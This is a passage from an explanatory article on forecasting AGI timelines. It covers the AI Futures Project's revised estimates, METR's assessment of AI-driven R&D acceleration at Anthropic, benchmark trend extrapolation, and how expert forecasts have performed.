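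The present uplift is hard to measure because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was about the lowest plausible figure. Using that figure in the formula makes the wait 44 months and moves the date to spring 2030. A forecast based on a trend can therefore depend on a guess about uplift, even if it looks more objective than a list of gaps.

The AI Futures Project found that all three quantities gave similar dates. It estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland thought he had been right to be cautious earlier, since his personal median of 2030 for the superhuman coder now looked better than his first model's forecast of December 2028.

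Three months later he had changed his mind. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that multiplier by November.

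If nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Their target closest to AGI is an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. According to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for the AI researcher had been about 2030.

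Most of their new methods also extrapolate. Extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028 for the AI researcher, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027. They also kept only the runs of their older model that matched the 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later.

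The public evidence for the estimate of 1.7 is weak. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Some of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes models Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi thinks the shorter forecasts are an improvement, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

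There is also evidence that an old gap remains open. On 20 November, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In 2025, FutureSearch expected a similar gap, working without clear instructions or automatic checks, to take the longest to close.

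Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar conclusion from company data. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict. He used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so his finding and METR's could both be right about different companies. But if he is right about OpenAI, benchmark trends are a poor guide to when AI will take over research there.

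### How the two methods have done

Past totals have predicted later totals fairly well. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on Epoch's index in December 2024. Adding 14 points a year gives 167 for September 2026, which matches Astra's score. This isn't a fair test, since Epoch calculated the rate partly from later models. A forecaster in June 2024 would have started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 and might have used 6 points a year, the rate for models without step-by-step reasoning. The forecast for September 2026 would then have been about 144, which is 23 points too low. The trend was steady both before and after reasoning models arrived, but the earlier scores didn't indicate that the rate would change.

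Scores on gap tests have been much harder to extrapolate. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% at its launch in March 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July. A straight line through those two scores reaches 62.7% around the start of 2029, but Astra reached that score in September 2026. On a test like this, a low score doesn't show whether a gap will last for years or is about to close.

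Experts have also tended to underestimate how quickly AI improves on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent results suggest the median expert it surveyed is substantially underestimating progress. These experts could still be right about when AGI will arrive if the last gap is in something the benchmarks don't measure. Forecasters on the Metaculus question made the opposite error, expecting one system to meet all four criteria sooner than it did.

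Individual forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of AI fully automating AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The predicted dates for AGI itself, including Khoja's, are still in the future, so the most important test of either method has not yet happened.
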